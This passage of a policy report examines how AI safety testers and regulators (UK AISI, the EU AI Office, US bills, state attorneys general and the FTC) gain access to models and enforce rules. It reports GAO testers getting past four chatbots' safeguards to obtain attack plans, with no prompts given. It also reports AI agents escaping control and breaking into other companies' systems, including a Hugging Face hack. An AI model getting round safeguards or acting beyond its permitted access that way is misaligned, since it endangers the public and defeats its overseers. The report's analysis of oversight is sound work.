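AISI's work has changed British law even less. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has repeatedly delayed the bill. Britain originally justified AISI by arguing that the government had to understand AI before regulating it. Three years later, the British government is among those that understand AI best, but developers still have no legal duty to let AISI test their models or to act on what it finds.

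The delay suggests that support for testing is a poor guide to political will, although three years is not long for a new field of law, and ministers may be reluctant to get ahead of the United States, where most of the companies are. A well-funded institute brings a government prestige and good relations with AI companies, while a law that could block their products would put both at risk. By Brinkerhoff's standard of sustained sacrifice, Britain has shown strong commitment to research on AI safety and much less to enforcement.

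### Whether voluntary access survives a refusal

In September 2026 Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That concern is reasonable if a model can find weaknesses in government networks, and it could justify a delay of a few weeks. The official also described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, but Bloomberg called it a change, and AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

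Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. It said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as one of two times within a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model.

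AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee about the missing model and stressed that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable ones. He could do little more than inform Parliament. A bigger budget for AISI would not have changed the companies' choice. They could disappoint AISI, which had no power to punish them, or annoy the White House, which had forced two models off the market three months earlier.

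Withholding one model did not end AISI's relationship with either company, so voluntary access can survive a refusal. It is less clear that AISI can still get the models that matter most, because governments and companies are most likely to hold back the most powerful ones, and developers have now seen that refusing has few consequences for them. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. It would not settle a conflict with American export controls, but it would give the company a reason to press the US government for permission.

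Public testers can also do useful work without anyone's permission. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Its staff posed as people planning either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Each chatbot at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the testers got round the safeguards every time. All four produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Outside experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would do damage.

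The GAO published these results without the prompts, the recipes or the names of the models that gave each answer. This showed that a public body can report alarming findings about American models without giving attackers instructions. The GAO could do this partly because it works for Congress and not the president. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the study, had a reason to use it. She is also expected to gain the power to call witnesses as head of the Senate's homeland security committee when Democrats take control in the new Congress.

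Secret tests start only after a model is public, and testers cannot examine its internal workings or see what a company has kept for its own use. Hiding the models' names also spared the company whose model did worst any embarrassment. Four tests, one per model, are too few to rank the companies, but repeated tests of the same kind could show which ones were improving. Such tests need little more than ordinary accounts, patient staff and experts to check the answers, so a country with no access to unreleased models could still run them.

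## Staffing a regulator that has legal powers: the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office can demand access to AI companies' models, which CAISI and AISI can only request, and the European Commission can fine a company that refuses. The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies but had not announced an order or a fine against any of them. The office is small and the Commission has reasons to be cautious, either of which could be limiting enforcement.

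### From a request to a fine

Model developers' duties took effect a year before the power to enforce them. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most capable models must also report serious incidents and reduce large-scale risks. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* lists four of these risks: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

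| Step | What the law allows | Use by December 4, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request information | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | More than 30 companies, with follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluate a model | Test it directly or through outside experts, with access to source code if needed | No formal evaluation announced |
| Order a change | Make the company reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
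| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None announced |

According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the maximum fine for withholding information from the office or obstructing an evaluation is 3 percent, the same as for breaking the main rules. Christoph's figure of 1 percent seems to come from a different part of the act, on misleading national authorities about AI systems. The difference matters because, if the maximum were much lower, a company with a serious fault to hide might find it cheaper to refuse access and pay the fine.

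The Commission can also close a case by making a company's commitments to reduce a risk legally binding, much as it does in competition law. This could get a fault repaired in months instead of years, but it could also let the Commission avoid a dispute without drawing attention. The wording of the commitments would show which had happened. A promise to let independent testers examine every new model before release would be much easier for outsiders to check than one like Meta's "best endeavours" in Nigeria.

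The office can get outside help in finding problems. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer, and employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Amendments to the act have also given the office more to do. It now supervises AI products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. To supervise these, it can inspect company premises and interview staff.

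### How many people it has

Published staff numbers differ because they come from different months and because some cover the whole office and others only its safety unit.

| Date | Whole office | Safety unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | – |
| June 2026 | 140 | 40 |
| July 2026 | 145 | 36 to 38 |
| September 2026 | – | About 40 |

The first figure comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the June figures in reply to a question, as Agence Europe reported. For July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who counted 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Next Web counted 36 in the safety unit. The September figure comes from New York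 Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). AFP's October total of about 125 is probably out of date.

The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts. Soares notes that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP described the expansion in July as already under way. Filling the posts may take longer than getting the money. In autumn 2025 the office planned to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. By the following July it had 145, having grown by roughly two people a month. At that rate, if recruitment starts in January 2027, the office will fill the last of the 38 posts in the second half of 2028.

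The policy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That target is much more ambitious than 160 for the whole office. The safety and compliance teams had a combined 72 people in July, and would have 110 if every new post went to them. Pour Demain argues that the planned staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. In an open letter it co-wrote in November, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it argues more specifically that the EU needs people who can verify developers' claims about test results and the computing power used in training, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

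That argument is convincing, because reading a company's safety report takes far fewer people than repeating its tests. But Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that with only about 35 people on enforcement, the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The safety unit would then have several people for each company, enough to ask good questions even if it could not check every answer.

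### Why hiring is slow

Transformer found AI Office job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these are good salaries by most standards, but leading AI companies pay some engineers more than a million dollars a year. The office can offer little more under the Commission's pay scales.

Staff must also be EU citizens, and the Commission is under informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that Europe has very few of the specialists the office needs. Many of them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

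The office has still attracted strong researchers, including people from Oxford, Google and AISI. Senior posts were harder to fill. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

AISI competes with the same companies for staff, yet it had about 250 people by August 2025. It could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two of the AI Office's staff left for AISI in 2025. So some of the office's hiring problems come from rules that European leaders could change, perhaps with an exception for a few dozen specialists. That they haven't done so is only weak evidence of low political will, since the rules cover the whole Commission and were not designed to hold back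 AI enforcement.

A private funder can do little about Commission salaries, but it could pay to train independent evaluators, whom the office can appoint for its tests. Christoph thinks qualified evaluators are even scarcer than the office's own staff.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law firm represents model developers. Mondaq gives August 29, which cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen on August 26 as saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week. She posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of August 29, which may explain Mondaq's date.

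The Commission confirmed on September 1 that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). There were two sets:

- **Safety:** about ten companies with the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release.
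- **Copyright:** about 20 companies had to explain what data they had trained their models on. The Commission chose companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions.

Virkkunen gave this breakdown in October, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq and Euractiv put the copyright group alone at more than 30, probably because they mistook the total for that group's figure. According to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen also named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had received requests. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* also lists Google.

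The requests, titled "Simple request for information", were a mild first step. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. The requests still gave the office more leverage than it had in the spring. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no access.

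The Commission then turned to the July break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents about them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On October 9 its scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control and the difficulty of monitoring models, according to the European Commission.

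On November 6 the office sent both companies more detailed questions, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

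On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The companies may argue that the act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could respond by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies had failed to properly assess the risks of their own research.

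### Signs of resolve and of reluctance

The clearest sign of reluctance is the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed most of them to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices, toys and lifts to August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports the official reasons as late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up authorities.

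The first reason is reasonable, because companies cannot easily follow standards that do not exist. The second is more awkward for the governments that approved the delay, because they had failed to set up the authorities. Fears about competitiveness were probably a motive too, since The New York Times found that they had slowed the act's implementation. The delay also has a lasting effect, because most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline.

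But the Omnibus is only partly a retreat. The new dates are fixed, whereas the Commission had proposed making them depend on whether the standards were ready. The amendments also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and they leave the August 2026 date for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission could have tried to postpone that date too if it had wanted to avoid a confrontation with American AI companies.

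The threat of American retaliation is the strongest reason to expect the Commission to be cautious. President Trump threatened tariffs over the Google fine just over a week before the AI powers took effect, and one EU official has admitted that the bloc may hesitate. Bloomberg notes that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further. Yet a month after the threat, the Commission sent its first requests, some of them to American companies.

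Its record under other laws also suggests that American pressure does not always stop it. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026) reports that by September Google had changed its search results to stop favouring its own services. The pressure may also ease. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, EU leaders hoped that a weakened Trump would make a global agreement on AI more likely.

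Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, and a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. Other commissioners sound less urgent. In LBC's *EU ‘satisfied for now’ on AI regulation, says justice commissioner*, Michael McGrath said the EU had appropriate rules and should now implement them. These statements are weak evidence for or against political will. According to etailment, the Commission is also building secure test environments, which are better evidence because they cost money and would be of little use to a regulator that didn't intend to examine models.

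Members of the European Parliament are less impressed. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. He belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism is unlikely to be partisan. Voss has also blamed a lack of staff, and argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. In May 2026 he and four members from other political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. One of them, Brando Benifei, has since told AFP that the office needs political backing and operational independence as well as staff, according to The New Indian Express.

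### National authorities and the case of Poland

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise most high-risk systems. Each member state had to name its authorities by August 2025, but in November 2026, 16 of the 27 had still not properly done so. Six, including Austria, Belgium and Hungary, had chosen nobody, and ten had made only provisional decisions. These figures come from a Politico report relayed by the Russian site 72news.ru in *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start legal proceedings against the governments that had missed the deadline.

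A shortage of AI experts does not explain why a government has not named an authority. Germany gave the main role to its existing Federal Network Agency and left finance to its financial supervisor, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Other governments could have done the same and hired specialists later. Coalition disputes or crowded parliamentary calendars may account for some of the delays, but AI oversight was evidently not a priority.

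Poland took a more ambitious route, planning a new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, to supervise AI across the whole economy (Króliński, 2026, *The AI Act's enforcement gap*), while France planned to divide the work among 14 existing bodies. The Polish government reasoned that AI specialists are scarce and that its agencies should not bid against each other for them. To make up for the new body's lack of knowledge about particular industries, its members would include representatives of the competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms regulators.

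Earlier drafts of the law gave the body an independent office. The finance ministry objected to the cost, and the draft of February 2026 put the staff who would do the daily work inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs. That ministry would also run the body's budget and infrastructure, although the body is supposed to oversee matters in the ministry's policy area independently. The draft had not yet reached parliament, which could still change the design.

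Suppose the members vote to investigate a recruitment tool made by a company whose investment the ministry wants. They would have the legal power to open the case, but ministry employees would have to collect the evidence. The minister could slow the case without overruling anyone, by leaving posts empty or giving the investigators other work. To an outsider, the delay would look like a shortage of capacity.

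Nothing suggests that Poland chose this arrangement to protect companies. Finance ministries often object to new agencies, and sharing a ministry's offices and payroll can save money. But a later minister could misuse the arrangement whatever the original motive. Poland could reduce the risk fairly cheaply by giving the body its own line in the state budget, making its investigators answer only to its chair, and requiring the ministry to publish any refusal to fill a post. Before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a funder offering to pay for Polish inspectors could ask for these changes first.

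### Too few people or too little resolve?

For general-purpose models, the record so far fits a shortage of staff slightly better than a lack of political will. The office sent its first requests within weeks, asked for more when the answers were inadequate, and may open formal cases after about five months. The Commission moved at a similar pace under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened a case against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Ireland's data protection commission imposed no fines before 2020, although its powers began in May 2018.

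The delay in asking detailed questions about the July break-ins is harder to attribute to staffing. The Commission sent them more than three months after the companies disclosed the incidents, though a few people could have drafted them in a week or two. It may have been waiting for answers to its first requests or working out whether the law applied. It may also have been worried about how Washington would react. Each step so far has been fairly easy politically, so it is not yet clear whether the Commission would go through with a politically difficult one.

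For high-risk systems, a lack of political will is a better explanation. Governments agreed to postpone the rules partly because they had been late themselves, and more than half of them missed a deadline that mainly required them to make a decision.

The events of 2027 should help to separate the two explanations:

| What to watch | If the main problem is too few people | If the main problem is too little resolve |
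| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic cases | Formal proceedings open early in the year and then move slowly, with many technical questions | The opening slips again without a legal reason, or the cases end in vague promises |
| The 38 extra posts | Evaluations and decisions increase as people arrive | The posts disappear from the budget, or people arrive and decisions do not increase |
| Choice of targets | The office starts with the riskiest models, wherever their developers are based | Chinese or smaller companies face orders, while American companies with similar faults do not |
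| High-risk rules | The December 2027 date holds, but national authorities open with few inspectors | Governments postpone the rules again or still have not named authorities |

The choice of targets may be the most revealing, because the office has sent the same kind of request to American and Chinese companies. A staff shortage could explain why it pursued only two or three of them, but not why it consistently spared those whose government had threatened tariffs.

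If a court decided that the act does not cover models in testing, the cases over the July break-ins might collapse however many staff the office had and however determined the Commission was, which would spoil the comparison. The absence of a fine by the end of 2027 would prove little, since even a determined regulator may need longer to build a case that survives an appeal. It would be more worrying if the office had not formally evaluated any models by then, or if it had found serious faults and the Commission had ordered nothing.

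## Laws and outside enforcers that keep oversight going when leaders are unwilling

The European Commission could still drop its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House has already stopped CAISI from publishing most of its tests. Legislators can make this kind of interference harder by writing protections into the law that creates an oversight body. They can also let people outside the leader's control enforce the rules, which probably works better because a government that captures one office still faces enforcement by the others.

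### Statutes, fixed terms and independent income

In 2010 Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises American lenders, most of the protections that reformers recommend. A statute listed its duties, and the central bank funded it without a yearly vote in Congress. Its director had a five-year term, and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to shrink the bureau to a small fraction of its size.

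Of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's protections, its statute held up best. In April 2025 the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the layoffs, partly because the remaining staff could not have carried out the duties the law requires. But the judge could not make the bureau pursue lenders, and it dropped many of its cases. CAISI has no such statute, as FedScoop noted in June 2026, so officials could rename it twice and change its tasks without asking Congress. A statute does not guarantee protection, however, since USAID had one and was still dismantled in 2025.

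By then the limit on dismissing the director was gone, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that the president must be free to remove the bureau's head. American inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments, have a weaker protection. The president can dismiss them but must first notify Congress and give reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without this notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Fixed terms may work better in countries whose courts will reinstate wrongly dismissed officials.

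Independent funding did not protect the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from its own leadership. The Federal Reserve pays the bureau what its director requests, up to a cap, and in February 2025 the acting director requested nothing. Congress then cut the cap by almost half. Fees from AI companies would protect a regulator from a hostile finance ministry, but a hostile director could decline to collect or spend them. A law can reduce this risk by setting the fees and requiring the regulator to collect them.

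### Deadlines, publication and automatic consequences

American courts can order an agency to act when it has unlawfully failed to, but the Supreme Court has limited this to specific actions that a law requires. A judge can enforce "publish a summary within 60 days of each test" but can do little with "protect the public from dangerous models". Courts also rarely review an agency's decision not to bring a particular case. They can therefore make an unwilling agency meet deadlines for writing rules and publishing reports, but usually can't make it punish anyone.

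Even a successful lawsuit can take years to change anything. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. Massachusetts and other states sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the agency had not given a lawful reason for refusing. The agency did not formally find that the gases endangered the public until December 2009, under a new president.

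A right to publish gives outsiders information they can act on. Brazil's space research institute, INPE, publishes satellite measurements of deforestation. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro called its figures false, and his government dismissed the director for defending them. INPE continued to publish, and that November it reported that deforestation had risen by about 30 percent. But in 2021 the government held back the annual figure until after a UN climate summit, although INPE had finished its report before the summit. A publication date fixed by law would have made the delay harder.

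Legislators can also pass a law in advance that requires regulators to act on a given test result. After American supervisors let insolvent lenders stay open in the 1980s, a 1991 law required regulators to restrict a bank's growth and dividends once its capital fell below set levels, and eventually to close it. The GAO, Congress's investigative office, found in 2011 that the law had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. One reason was that capital tends to fall only after a bank is in serious trouble. An automatic rule for AI would need a test that detects danger early and that developers cannot easily train their models to pass.

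A stronger version forbids a sale until the product passes. American drug companies cannot sell a new medicine without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so a slow regulator costs them money. In 1992 they accepted fees that paid for more reviewers. Under a rule like this, companies want the regulator to have enough staff, though they also push it to approve things quickly. Under most AI laws, by contrast, a company can release a model unless an official stops it, so it benefits when the regulator is understaffed or timid.

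### H.R. 9363

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would write CAISI into law but give it few other protections. The June 16 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISI's current budget, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The Commerce Department could pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns, which should help with hiring. The centre would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

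The draft gives the director no fixed term, so the White House could still have forced out Collin Burns after four days. It requires the Commerce Department to appoint the first director within three months but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves. The director "may" publish test results but is not required to. A director who wanted to publish in June could have cited that clause, but the White House could have replaced them.

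One modest clause might have changed more, because it would include the director in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Officials might then have given more weight to CAISI's tests when they restricted Anthropic's models.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed removing the limit on experts, then withdrew that proposal too. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI needed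 more money. Despite support from both parties and the White House, CAISI's budget had not increased by November.

The bill was not law by early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before new members take office in January 2027. The same committee approved a similar bill in September 2024, but it advanced no further and lapsed. House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements of that earlier bill from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

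### The plan to license auditors

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed federal licences for AI auditors in a discussion draft in June. CAISI's director would have issued them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The version they introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the job to a new under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary. It also drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers.

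The bill would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety rules. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether those rules are good enough.

At least every six months, the licensed auditor would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not hold back a bad report. The under secretary could order a new assessment to check an auditor's findings, much as the engineering colleges checked auditors' findings in Gujarat.

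An unwilling under secretary could still prevent the licensed audits from ever starting by not licensing any auditors. The yearly audits begin a year after the bill becomes law, but the licensed ones begin a year after the under secretary licenses the first auditor with room for a client. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for writing the licensing rules, which a court could enforce, but no deadline for granting a licence. Its ban on new state audit requirements takes effect whether or not anyone has been licensed. Legislators could fix this by letting developers use a state-approved auditor if the under secretary has licensed nobody by a certain date.

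Other clauses depend on officials' goodwill. The under secretary can raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. The bill's fees on developers cover only the cost of registering them, not of supervising auditors or going to court. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary decides whether to suspend the model.

The penalties are much higher than in Illinois. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day.

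The table compares what the two bills would have changed if they had been fully in force in 2026.

| Event in 2026 | H.R. 9363 | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House forces out CAISI's director | No protection | No protection |
| White House stops CAISI from publishing | The director could choose to publish, at the risk of dismissal | Redacted audits of the largest developers would be public anyway |
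| Officials restrict Anthropic's models without clear reasons | CAISI would have a voice in White House discussions | Officials would have to give written reasons for any lasting order based on an imminent catastrophe |
| AI models break into other organisations' systems | No effect on developers | Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours |

The third row has a large exception. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act itself, but they could try to get around it by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners. They could also impose a temporary order of up to 45 days without a technical assessment, and courts could not normally review the order during that time. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, which is within that 45-day limit.

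The bill went to House committees on July 23 and had not become law by December. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Even with 56 of 100 senators from January, Democrats would need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and many more to override a veto.

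### State attorneys general

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's general law against unfair and deceptive business practices, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim required an AI law. He alleged the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

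California had strong financial reasons to leave OpenAI alone, but Attorney General Bonta sued the company anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The officials who depend most on that revenue could not simply tell Bonta to drop the case, because California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor.

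The suit came less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but it may take years to resolve. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each alleged incident once, the total would be $200,000. If it counted every person whom OpenAI allegedly misled, the total could reach billions. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. Those orders would probably matter more than the fines.

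Republican attorneys general have also acted. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over harm to users, including children, and Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded information about the July attack. An AI company that wants to avoid state enforcement therefore has to contend with dozens of elected officials who have different supporters.

The federal government can still limit what states do. In February the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on AI safety plans and incident reports. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

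The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue under it, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put their suits on hold. A reluctant federal attorney general could use this to take over a state's case and settle it cheaply. California's current suit would probably survive, because the act does not affect general laws that do not target AI developers.

Few attorneys general employ people who can examine an advanced model, so a shared technical team might be a good use of a funder's money. But private money also brings risks. From 2017, a New York University centre used a Bloomberg Philanthropies grant to place lawyers in attorneys general's offices for environmental work, and critics said a donor was buying prosecutions. It would be easier to defend paying for testers who publish their methods and letting the states choose the cases.

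### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

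Like California, the FTC is using an old power, its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. Unlike CAISI, it can make a company answer questions under oath. A first case often ends in a settlement with no fine, but a company that breaks the settlement can face a very large penalty. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy settlement.

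The FTC is less independent than it used to be. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, although the law allows dismissal only for cause, and that September the Supreme Court let him keep one of them out of office while it considered her case. The subpoenas might therefore be evidence that an agency can act even when the White House prefers voluntary rules, or the White House might be using them to pressure companies it dislikes. Anthropic had been feuding with the administration, but OpenAI received a subpoena too. It would be more worrying if the FTC dropped one company's case after that company settled its dispute with the president.

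### Private lawsuits and whistleblowers

Private plaintiffs can sue without an official's permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by writers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. By comparison, Ireland's data protection commission had by then collected only about €20 million from all its fines.

American federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show an injury, even when a law says citizens may sue. The writers who sued Anthropic could show that it had copied particular books, but someone who merely faces a slightly higher risk of a cyberattack would struggle to show any injury. Private lawsuits are therefore most useful after harm has happened. They may still deter carelessness, because a published test that a company ignored would help a later victim prove negligence.

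Whistleblowers mainly provide information. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, mostly from 1996 to 2004. Of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the financial markets regulator 7 percent. In health care, employees exposed 41 percent. Employees there can often sue a company for cheating the government and keep part of the money recovered, even if the government declines to join the case. The gap suggests that rewards matter, though health care may differ in other ways too. An AI company's staff could use the same law only if the company had defrauded the government, for instance by lying about safety to win a government contract.

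The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool lets insiders stay anonymous even while they answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that complain about a model they build on must give their names, which may discourage those that depend on the developer. Both channels lead to the AI Office and the Commission, so if the Commission did not want to act, they would give it better information without making it more willing. A whistleblower law is more useful if it also protects people who go to a court, a legislator or, as a last resort, a journalist.

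### Brazil's public prosecutors

Brazil gave outside enforcers much stronger protection. A 1985 law let public prosecutors sue polluters in the civil courts, and the 1988 constitution made the prosecutors independent of ministers, who cannot transfer them or tell them which cases to bring. Prosecutors are hired by competitive examination and have tenure for life after two years. They can demand documents, sue government agencies as well as companies, and negotiate settlements that a court will enforce.

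Lesley McAllister's *Making Law Matter* (2008) examined the environmental work of Brazilian prosecutors in the states of São Paulo and Pará. McAllister found that the prosecutors made environmental law more effective, partly by pressing the agencies responsible for applying it. Officials who ignored a violation now risked action by a prosecutor as well as by a minister. But the prosecutors often depended on those same agencies for technical evidence.

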